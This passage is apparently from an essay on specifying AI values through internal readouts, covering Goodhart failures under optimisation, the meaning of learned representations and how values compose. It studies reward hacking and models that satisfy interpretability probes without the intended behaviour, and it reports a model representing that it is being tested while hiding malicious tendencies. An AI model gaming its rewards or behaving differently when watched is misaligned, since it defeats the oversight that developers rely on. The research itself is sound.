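k is the number of features the rewards depend on, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for 10.

The formula gives a number that is sufficient, so far fewer than 20 billion might be enough, although the post treats that figure as a minimum. The post also assumes that somebody has already identified the k features, but identifying them is a large part of the problem.

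The post proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. That result would be informative, although predictions could also level off because the questions were too alike or people's answers were inconsistent.

Measurements inside models give mixed evidence on whether value representations share a few dimensions. For each of the ten Schwartz values, Han and colleagues extracted the direction that the ordinary and prompted vectors share. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among these directions, compared with about 22% for ten random ones. But Reblitz-Richardson needed five dimensions to capture 90% of the variance among six moral foundations, which is the most that six directions can need. Both studies started from short lists of named values, which limited how many dimensions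 they could find.

One reader of the post objected that a single direction for "goodness" doesn't make goodness simple. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but sending its coordinate to an alien unfamiliar with elephants wouldn't explain what an elephant is. The direction works only because the rest of the network contains that knowledge. Another participant replied that the knowledge can't be unlimited, since an 8-billion-parameter model fits in about 8 gigabytes and also stores much other knowledge. That limits how large a description of goodness has to be, but 8 gigabytes is far too much for an engineer to read.

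A short summary of people's ratings may also have no meaningful parts. Suppose people rate letters for honesty and kindness, each with a variance of 1, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, then gives

(honesty + kindness)/√2, with 90% of the variance
(honesty − kindness)/√2, with 10% of the variance

The first component adds honesty and kindness together, and the second measures the difference between them, so neither component matches honesty or kindness alone. The first predicts most ratings well because honest letters are usually kind too. But it scores both a kind lie (honesty −1, kindness +1) and an unkind truth (honesty +1, kindness −1) as zero. To tell the tenant's comforting lie from a blunt admission that he can't pay, the engineer needs the second component, which a summary designed to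 keep 90% of the variance would discard.

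## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy a learned concept?

A deception readout that works well on ordinary letters can fail once an engineer trains a system to score well on it. Training pushes the system toward outputs with high scores, including those that score highly only because the readout is wrong about them.

### Training a model on its own features

Prasad and colleagues ran the most direct trial so far, trying to reduce made-up claims, or hallucinations, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model first answered about 20,000 fact-heavy prompts, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, extracted nearly 5 million claims from the answers and judged 23% of them unsupported. Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes on the original model's activations. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that a claim is made up. If the estimate is at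 least 0.7, the model has to reconsider the claim and can keep, correct or retract it. The last two probes grade corrections and retractions.

The reward is the score from one of these last two probes, multiplied by scores for legibility and substance. The frozen copy of the original model that supplies the probes' activations also reads the text to score both qualities. In practice, an illegible reply received a reward of −0.2, and a reply that kept the claim or didn't specify what was wrong received 0.

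Training ran for 360 steps. In the final test, the model wrote 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim, and the probes helped pick one. Of the 58% fall in hallucinations, 10 points came from the trained model's unaided answers, 35 from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, and 13 from corrections and retractions that resolved a claim. Prasad and colleagues got 24.9 points by placing corrections in the untrained model's text, so training doesn't account for all of the 35. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10 points didn't come from saying less.

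The trained model also became worse at defending true claims. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The untrained model kept 29% to 44% of these, and the trained model kept almost none. The 58% figure already accounts for this loss, which reflects a gap in the reward. The model was never rewarded for keeping a claim, and the probes that graded corrections and retractions were trained only on claims that the grader had judged unsupported. Those probes saw no examples of needless retractions, so they were not trained to score them lower.

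In about 3% of answers, an inserted correction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, in an answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it did not know the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

Gemini both supplied the labels and measured the result, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. They didn't test much stronger optimisation, which they acknowledge might change the outcome. They also didn't test a concept like deception. A web search can often show whether a claim is true, but not whether a letter to a landlord is misleading.

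*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a failure with another kind of internal feature. The researchers used SAE features from Octo-Base, a network that controls a simulated robot, to choose among candidate movements. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as with random movements. It succeeded in all four when Octo-Base acted normally. Four trials are very few, but the difference from Prasad and colleagues' results has a plausible explanation. They trained their reward probes on graded outcomes, whereas these SAE features only tended to accompany success.

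### Why selection finds the errors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot whose success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain.

A learned reward can fail in the same way while looking accurate. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The good answer has a true acceptability of 0.9 and a reward-model score of 0.62, the mediocre one 0.6 and 0.48, and the bad one 0.4 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. But the bad answer has the highest score, so a system that only maximises the score will always give it.

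Selection also favours errors that are small and random. Let V be a letter's true value, and let the readout give R = V + error. Suppose value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). They then contribute equally to the variation in R, so

average V, given R = r/2 when the reading is r

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The readings have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest reading among 1,000 letters is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. About 2.3 of that is the letter's true value, and the rest is error. This is still better than a random letter, whose true value is 0 on average, but a perfect readout would have found a letter with a true value of about 3.24. The same arithmetic applies to a planner that aims at a concept directly, as in Wentworth's proposal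 to retarget the search.

The table compares this noisy readout with a faulty one that is exactly right for 999 letters in 1,000 but scores the remaining letter between a hundred and a million points too high. For each readout, it gives the average true value of the top-ranked letter.

| Letters compared | Perfect readout | Noisy readout | Faulty readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
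| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 letters, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and with 10,000 letters it is almost certain. When that happens, the winning letter is worth 0 on average. An engineer who compared the two readouts on 100 letters would probably choose the faulty one.

### When the gain disappears

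The faulty readout behaves like one with heavy-tailed error, which means that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such error can remove the whole benefit of selection. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of outputs with very high readings falls back to that of unselected outputs. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, average true value keeps rising with the reading, as long as true value has no upper limit.

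Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalising training for moving the model too far from the original. They maximise

average reading − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed, and β sets the penalty's weight. Kwa and colleagues show that this gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Only one output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If training raises that to one in a thousand, the average reading goes up by more than 1, at a cost in KL of about

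0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.014

Training could produce the same increase by making errors above a million occur in one in a million outputs, with a penalty of only about 0.00003. The other outputs would stay the same, so true value would hardly change. If errors are normally distributed, the penalty for this strategy grows as the errors get larger, because large errors are so much rarer to begin with.

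Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. This suggests that the errors have thin tails too, although the researchers couldn't search all possible texts.

But thin tails don't explain what happens in practice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score that a better reward model gives. They saw this both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of n answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors aren't independent of true value.

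They give an example in which this matters. The readout is exact for very good and very bad letters, but its error has a variance of 4 for letters worth between −1 and 1. The errors average zero for letters of every value, and their tails are thin. Even so, a reading of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling letter with a huge error than from a letter actually worth 10. Kwa and colleagues say that the true value of the selected letters approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, because selection favours the top of the middling range, but their point holds because the true value never rises further.

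*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when selection starts to do harm on problems with a right answer. Suppose correct answers have readings with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers read higher on average but wrong ones vary more, picking the best of n answers first raises accuracy and then lowers it. Under normal distributions, the highest wrong reading catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

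n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the standard deviation for wrong answers from 1.5 to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. The safe amount of selection therefore depends heavily on this standard deviation, which an engineer can estimate only by checking many wrong answers.

Training can also raise the success rate while making some errors more common. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer, using learned rewards based on how its performance looked. Success went up, but so did the share of attempts that failed because the robot acted on the wrong object, a problem that the success rate alone would not reveal. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success at least as much without increasing those failures.

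### What reward models represent

If engineers could see what a reward model responds to, they might find its errors before training does. In a typical reward model, the last step is a weighted sum of the final activation,

r = w · h + b

so w is the direction along which the model represents "better". Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models built on Llama 3 with about 695 pairs of better and worse replies for each. Nadaf measured how far apart the two replies were along w at every layer. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through. Earlier layers might represent the same preference along another direction, which this measure would miss.

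An engineer can also split the sum into the contributions of the network's parts, but a large contribution from one part doesn't show that the reward depends on that part. Nadaf tested this by swapping each part's activity between the better and the worse reply and measuring how much the reward changed. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of swapping its activity was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. One likely reason is that other parts compensate for the change.

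Ordinary language models also seem to estimate their own chances of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations from before it started to answer. The networks predicted this about as well from less than 1% of the numbers in a layer as from the whole layer. Xu and colleagues then set the most important 1% to zero in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one early layer at a time. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while zeroing a random 1% made almost no difference.

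Recall of facts barely suffered in the layer where Xu and colleagues also tested it. They still consider the evidence preliminary, partly because the numbers they call "value neurons" may overlap with unusually large ones that the network could need for other reasons. The "value" here is the probability of a correct answer, which doesn't measure whether an action is good, since a model could expect to succeed at deceiving a landlord.

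### How well do the defences work?

Training a model against a readout of its internals can teach it to satisfy the readout without producing the intended behaviour. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has drawn criticism for this reason. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* repeats the common warning that optimisation pressure on an interpretability tool eventually degrades it. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that people need such tools to test alignment independently, and that a tool can't do this once it has been used as a reward.

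When the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Measurements at 360 training steps support this. After training, corrections and retractions succeeded about 55% of the time whether the probes that selected them read the frozen copy or the trained model. The detection probes, which never set the reward, caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after. This is some evidence that an engineer can keep a few readouts out of the reward and use them as tests. But a frozen probe can still misjudge particular texts, and training can still lead the model to produce those texts, as with any other fixed reward model.

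**Simple probes.** Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write up to 256 replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose among them. The share of chosen replies that resolved the claim rose from 17% with one candidate to 34% with 256, without falling along the way. When the model graded the same candidates in words, the share reached only 22%. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on such written grades made the model hallucinate more.

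This supports using probes rather than the model's own stated opinion, but it doesn't show that the probes' simplicity helped. They also took a lot of data to train, with 489,260 graded replies for the correction probe alone. Training on too little data can make a learned reward a poor guide to the real goal. In *Value Internalization* (2024), researchers trained a learned reward on a twelfth of the usual data, and the agent then earned more and more of this reward while reaching its real goal less often.

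**Several independent readouts.** Averaging four noisy readouts with independent errors would raise the true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 letters from 2.3 to 2.9. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the value would rise only to 2.5, and even an unlimited number of readouts would keep it below 2.7. Probes that share activations and labels will probably share many errors. Earlier studies cited in *Whether or Where?* (2026) found that groups of reward models reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, though those results are for separate reward models, not probes. The trial on hallucinations doesn't test this defence, because its four probes measure different things.

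Prasad and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. They also replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 steps, so the penalty didn't always measure distance from the original. Even so, the average change in the model's predictions within claims was small, less than 0.02 per word-piece. The trial's success is therefore evidence about fairly mild optimisation.

KL is also a poor warning sign. In *CriticHack*, robots trained on a reward that increased wrong-object failures ended up about as far from the original policy as robots trained on rewards that didn't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of n outputs avoids the most extreme failure that a KL penalty allows. The reward can grow only slowly with n, but true value isn't guaranteed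 to grow with it.

An engineer can also cap the readings, as Prasad and colleagues did at 0.95. This prevents one enormous error from dominating, but it removes real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would become insensitive to very large gains or losses.

An engineer can keep checking outputs during training and refit the probe on the new labels, which would also help with ordinary drift. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) updates a linear probe at every training step, and the probe predicts expected reward about as well as a separate network does. But the reward itself comes from an external checker, and the probe only supplies a baseline for comparison, so this isn't evidence that a refitted probe would work as a training target.

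Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive checker when a probe is unsure. That would save money, but it would miss the readout's confident errors, where selection does the most harm. In the faulty-readout example, every fault is among the top 1% of readings, so those are the readings to check. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading every reply with Gemini for 300 steps would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes. At that price, grading only the top 1% would cost about $3,400.

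## Does an internal representation have a definite meaning?

An engineer who checks a readout's highest scores for errors assumes that the readout has a definite meaning, such as deception, and that its scores can therefore be wrong. Byrnes's example of the videos gives a reason to doubt this, because the activations the engineer finds might mean human flourishing or only that a person is saying the words "human flourishing".

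| Video | Are people flourishing? | Does anyone say the words? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor praises "human flourishing" over film of a healthy village | Yes | Yes |
| A mechanic reviews a car | No | No |
| A silent film shows the same village | Yes | No |
| A dictator promises "human flourishing" during a famine | No | Yes |

If all her examples resemble the doctor and the mechanic, both meanings fit them perfectly. Suppose one number in the activation tracks flourishing and another tracks the words, so the doctor's video gives (1, 1) and the mechanic's gives (0, 0). Any probe whose two weights add up to 1 then scores both videos correctly. A training method that favors small weights would produce (0.5, 0.5). Those weights give both the silent film and the dictator a score of 0.5, which matches neither meaning. Labeling the silent film and the dictator's video would solve this, because only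 (1, 0) fits all four labels.

More videos can't rule out a third meaning, "flourishing shown in a video", because every example is a video. Byrnes suggests that the AI may need some training with a robot body to learn that the world is real and videos aren't.

### Why more examples may not be enough

Several well-known philosophical arguments suggest that some ambiguity would remain however many examples she collected.

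In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". The linguist can't tell which by pointing, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage. He could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "same". If he translates it as "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's answers fit rabbit parts too.

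If this is right, an engineer could replace the label "person" with "stage in a person's life", as long as she also changed her labels for counting and identity. The argument relies on the premise that only behaviour counts as evidence for a translation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from this restriction. In David Lewis's version of the problem, for example, the interpreter can use every physical fact about a person. An engineer can likewise examine a network's activations and weights.

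Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies even to someone who knows which sentences are true. Suppose the world contains only Ann, her landlord Bob and their neighbour Cy. Ann deceives Bob, and nobody else deceives anyone.

| Expression | Usual meaning | Permuted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | Cy |
| "Cy" | Cy | Ann |
| "deceives" | A relation that holds only from Ann to Bob | A relation that holds only from Bob to Cy |

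"Ann deceives Bob" is true under both interpretations, and "Bob deceives Ann" is false under both. Every other sentence can be reinterpreted in the same way without changing whether it is true, so the truth of sentences doesn't determine what their words refer to. Similarly, an engineer who knew only how a network's features relate to each other couldn't tell what those features represent.

She usually knows more than that, because she can see which letters activate a feature. Putnam answers such appeals to causes by saying that a theory of causes is just more theory, and that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted too. His argument therefore assumes that nothing fixes reference except the truth of what people say, including what they say about causes.

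Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) defines an object as "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald that people have examined is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines in time are blue. Likewise, a feature that means "deceptive and in a test" fits all of an engineer's test labels as well as one that means "deceptive". Labels alone therefore don't determine how a readout generalises. This argument assumes that every hypothesis that fits the data is equally well supported, but real learning methods prefer some hypotheses to others.

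This alternative is realistic because a model may represent that it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports such representations in a Claude model. Removing them sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that the model had concealed.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. Her past answers fit both rules. She could reply that she was always disposed to say 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition doesn't establish which answer is right.

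The engineer can find out the probe's readout for any letter by running her network on it. Suppose the readout stays low for every lie in a letter over ten pages long. It could be an incorrect readout of deception or a correct readout of "deception in short letters", and the computation is the same either way. Kripke's argument assumes that facts about a speaker alone must determine both what the speaker means and which answers are correct. On his reading of Wittgenstein, there are no such facts, and the standard of correctness comes from a community whose members correct each other. The engineer can set a standard for her probe by deciding what she wants it to detect. This defines what counts as an error, but it doesn't establish that the network's internal representation means deception.

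### What could fix the meaning

Lewis responds in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble each other. Green is more natural than grue, and addition is more natural than "quaddition". On his view, the best interpretation of a word both fits how people use it and gives it a natural meaning. He thinks this also answers Putnam, because which properties are natural depends on the world and not on anyone's theory of it. The natural latents theorem gives one mathematical account of which variables are natural.

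In Byrnes's example, though, naturalness could favour the wrong meaning. A person saying two particular words is a fairly simple pattern, while flourishing is vague and disputed. Many evaluative concepts may have the same problem. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a chess pawn, which is a pawn because of the rules people adopt, not because of anything in the wood. Consent may also depend more on people's rules than on physical features, unlike a concept such as "green".

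Other theories consider what causes a state and what it does. According to Chalmers, most of them use one or both of two principles: that a state represents what it carries information about in suitable conditions, and that its meaning depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. He notes a widespread view that neither is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and how a state is used is often compatible with several meanings.

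A causal theory also has to identify which of its many causes an activation represents. Suppose a tenant deceives a landlord, someone writes about it, and the text produces an activation in the network. The activation could represent deception, a description of deception, or just certain words.

Teleological theories narrow the options to what evolution or training selected a state to track, but this doesn't always give one answer. For example, a frog snaps at both flies and small dark pellets. Its detector is wrong about the pellets if it represents food, but right about both if it represents small dark moving things. Supporters of these theories disagree about which it represents.

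Language models raise a similar question. Their initial training rewards predicting text, so it may select for a feature that tracks what writers call deceptive, and later training may use the same feature for something else. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that these stages have different objectives and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as selection.

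Meaning may also depend on facts outside the network. In Putnam's Twin Earth example from 1975, another planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there who says "water" refers to that liquid, even if her internal states match those of someone on Earth. By the same reasoning, two internally identical AIs could have different goals if one learned about real landlords and the other about simulated ones. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can include facts about the environment or use a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description may be good enough for predicting what an AI will do, but it is less useful for specifying values, because "the people around here" could also refer to characters in a simulation.

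### Testing one probe

Harding asks what evidence would support the claim that a network represents a property, without choosing between these theories. She proposes three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model's activations represent deception when it judges whether letters would mislead a landlord.

The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about deception. The engineer tests this by training a probe on some letters and measuring its prediction loss on others. If half the letters are deceptive, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each label, and

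information in the activations ≥ 1 − average loss

A loss of 0.3 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about deception.

For the use criterion, the model also has to rely on that information. The engineer changes an activation so that probes for deception become less certain, while probes for other properties, such as the letter's tone, give nearly the same results. Nobody knows exactly how the network's later layers read the activation, so she should train several plausible probes and check them all. The model's answers should then get worse in the expected way. In an example from Harding's paper, a model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should bring both to about 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" wouldn't show that the model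 had used this information.

The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can be wrong about deception. Suppose a tenant writes in a letter that he sent the rent on Monday but leaves out that the bank rejected the payment on Tuesday. The probe gives a low reading, and the model classifies the letter as not misleading. If the engineer changes the activations to correct the reading and the model then gives the right answer, this is evidence that the model had misrepresented the letter.

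Researchers have run tests of this kind on a network trained to play the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that probes read the state of the board from the network's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. When researchers changed an activation so that a black piece registered as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, as Chalmers describes. But Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that simple linear probes worked much better for "mine" and "my opponent's" than for "black" and "white". Whether black pieces count as "mine" changes each turn, so comparing turns shows which pair of labels fits better.

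Given videos like the silent film, Harding's tests can also distinguish flourishing from talk about flourishing, but they can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because every example would get the same label under both descriptions. The probes for the two descriptions would be identical, so no intervention could affect one without affecting the other.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria only show what a system represents for a particular task. This matters for value specification because a feature that represents deception when the model judges letters might not represent it when the model negotiates. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers that criterion redundant for its own purposes, and adds coherence and uniformity to its standards for beliefs.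 An engineer who wants one deception readout for letters, contracts and speech would also need something like uniformity.

### Finding a concept is not finding a goal

Even if a feature means deception, its activity doesn't show what the model represents about deception or whether deceiving is one of its goals. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying the full thought isn't enough, because a system could represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group either as a belief or as a goal.

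Chalmers therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which means identifying whole thoughts and the attitude the system takes to each, such as belief or desire. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's important attitudes. In his chess example, the log includes the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move will probably win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

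Current methods do only part of this. Feng and colleagues (2024), whom Chalmers discusses, used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". But Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. SAE features don't reliably reveal attitudes either. A sycophancy feature may be active because the model is being sycophantic, and a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

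Actions can provide some evidence about goals because a system will usually do what it believes will achieve its goals. Suppose a model drafts a message falsely telling the landlord that the tenant has paid, and the engineer then tells the model that the landlord has already seen the bank records. The model may look for another lie if its goal is to deceive the landlord, or just ask for an extension if its goal is to get the tenant more time. This test is less useful if the model realises that it is being tested.

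Byrnes's plan partly avoids this problem, because the engineer herself attaches value to the concept. But he admits that it is odd to call a concept good. An action or a state of the world can be good, because someone can do the action or try to bring about the state. "The moon" is not an action or a state of the world, and a person who came to love the moon might go there or might collect moon-themed trading cards. Similarly, an AI that values the concept of flourishing could value pictures of flourishing, so the engineer needs to find the concept and also specify what should be true of flourishing.

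### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues' paper on Claude provides evidence about whether a representation stands for a word or for the thing the word describes. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each word-piece in the model's vocabulary. They measure how small changes to the activation h affect the model's final activation, both at the same point in the text and later, and average the results over 1,000 prompts:

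J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into word scores gives one direction per word-piece. Activity along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely to output "Spanish" at some point, even if not immediately.

Experiments suggest that these directions affect more than the model's use of the words that define them. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe one test in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model read a Spanish passage, and researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French. When asked for the language's word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and when asked for the country's old currency, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". This is good evidence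 that the model uses the representation to reason about the language and the country where people speak it.

But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so it must have other information about the language that the swap didn't change. A representation of deception could be divided in the same way, with one part affecting what a model writes about deception and another affecting whether it deceives. An engineer who specified values using only the first part might get a model that judges letters well but still writes misleading ones.

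A training experiment gives some reason to think that the parts of a model behind its speech and its conduct aren't completely separate. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though the researchers hadn't trained that directly. Representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in these situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So representations that the researchers identified through speech can also affect conduct. This doesn't show that the "honest" representation means honesty, because a representation of how an honest assistant usually behaves could have the same effect.

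The lens has other limits. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single word-piece, so it has no one direction for "human flourishing". It also returns words without the model's attitude toward them, so the words alone don't show whether a model has noticed a deception or is planning one. For example, "fake" became active when the model read fabricated search results, and "trick" became active in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

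### Which ambiguities matter in practice?

Other meanings for a deception readout differ in whether any evidence could rule them out.

| Alternative meaning | Where it differs from "deceptive" | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Contains words about fraud | Honest letters about fraud, and lies that use ordinary words | Labels for both kinds of letter |
| Deceptive and in a test | Lies outside tests | Tests that the model can't recognise, or interventions on its representation of being tested |
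| Deceptive in a short letter | Long lies | Labels for long letters |
| Written during a deceptive stage in a person's life, where every deceptive act counts as such a stage | Nowhere | Nothing |

The ambiguity about life stages affects human language just as much, but a landlord and tenant can agree on a lease without settling whether "tenant" refers to a person or to a series of stages. The ambiguity also makes no difference to a fixed readout, because every letter gets the same score under both meanings, and a system trained on those scores would behave the same way. It could matter after a change in the AI's ontology, when two meanings that had always agreed might begin to apply to different cases, as the meanings of "dead" did after the invention of ventilators.

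A more serious alternative is "what a careful human reader would call deceptive". This differs from deception whenever a lie fools the reader, but if people supply the labels, they will mislabel those lies too. The engineer can create some correctly labelled examples herself. For instance, she might forge a bank statement well enough to fool her labellers, attach it to a tenant's letter and label the letter as deceptive. However, she can do this only with lies she can invent or later uncover. A more capable system might find lies that nobody can detect, and she would have no correctly labelled examples of those.

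## Can values be built from separate concepts?

Suppose the engineer had solved every problem discussed so far. Her readouts for help, deception, suffering and dozens of other concepts are accurate, measure what she thinks they measure, and stay accurate as the system learns. She would still need a formula to combine the readings into an overall verdict, and some philosophers doubt that one exists.

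### Sums and wholes

The simplest formula is a sum. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the example of a life, whose value on this view is the total of how well each day goes. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argued that a whole can be worth far more or far less than the sum of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, perhaps none. Awareness doesn't seem to supply the rest, because being aware of something dull isn't worth much either. Yet Moore thought the two together have great value. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities, though some doubt that any exist, as in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*.

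A case involving cruelty makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that harmless pleasure is worth +1 and a victim's suffering is worth −5. If a torturer enjoys the suffering, adding the two gives −4, so his pleasure makes the situation slightly better. Most people would say that it makes the situation worse. If they judge the whole to be worth −8, this rule fits:

V = p − 5s − 4t

Here p is 1 if someone feels pleasure, s is 1 if someone suffers, and t is 1 if the pleasure is pleasure in the suffering. The last part is an interaction term, which applies only when pleasure and suffering are both present and related in this way. It can't just be p × s, because p and s are also both 1 when a stranger across town enjoys an ice cream while the victim suffers, and the stranger has done nothing to make things worse. The engineer therefore needs a readout for the relation between the pleasure and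 the suffering, just as she needed one for who is deceiving whom.

The parts and their relation still determine the value of the whole. The example therefore refutes additive composition but not compositionality.

Moore insisted that a part keeps the same value inside a whole as outside it. On his view, the torturer's pleasure is still worth +1, and the −4 belongs to the whole. One could instead say that the pleasure itself has become bad and is worth −3. The total is −8 either way, so an engineer who only needs the total doesn't have to choose between the two views.

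### Reasons that change sides

The second description is closer to the view of Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism. Particularists deny that morality depends on principles. Dancy's main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that it is funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral the same fact might be a reason to keep quiet.

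Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that affect them. An enabler allows something to be a reason, as a receptive audience does for the joke. A defeater stops it from being a reason at all, which might happen if the joke is offensive. Other conditions strengthen or weaken a reason.

The formula for the tenant's letter already has this structure:

V = u × (1 − d × t)

In this formula, t measures whether a third party is the recipient. A third party is an enabler, because without one, deception doesn't affect the value. Deceiving a third party is a defeater, because when d and t are both 1, making the letter more helpful doesn't increase the value. So reasons can depend on context in the way Dancy describes and still follow a one-line rule.

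Critics of particularism make the same point about ethics in general. Kant, on one reading, held that an act's making someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness is consistent with the moral law. This is a form of holism in which a principle determines when happiness counts. Some reversals in animal motivation also follow a rule. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes rats that normally dislike intense salt but come to want and like it when they are short of salt. A model of the rats' values could represent this with one interaction between salt and salt deprivation.

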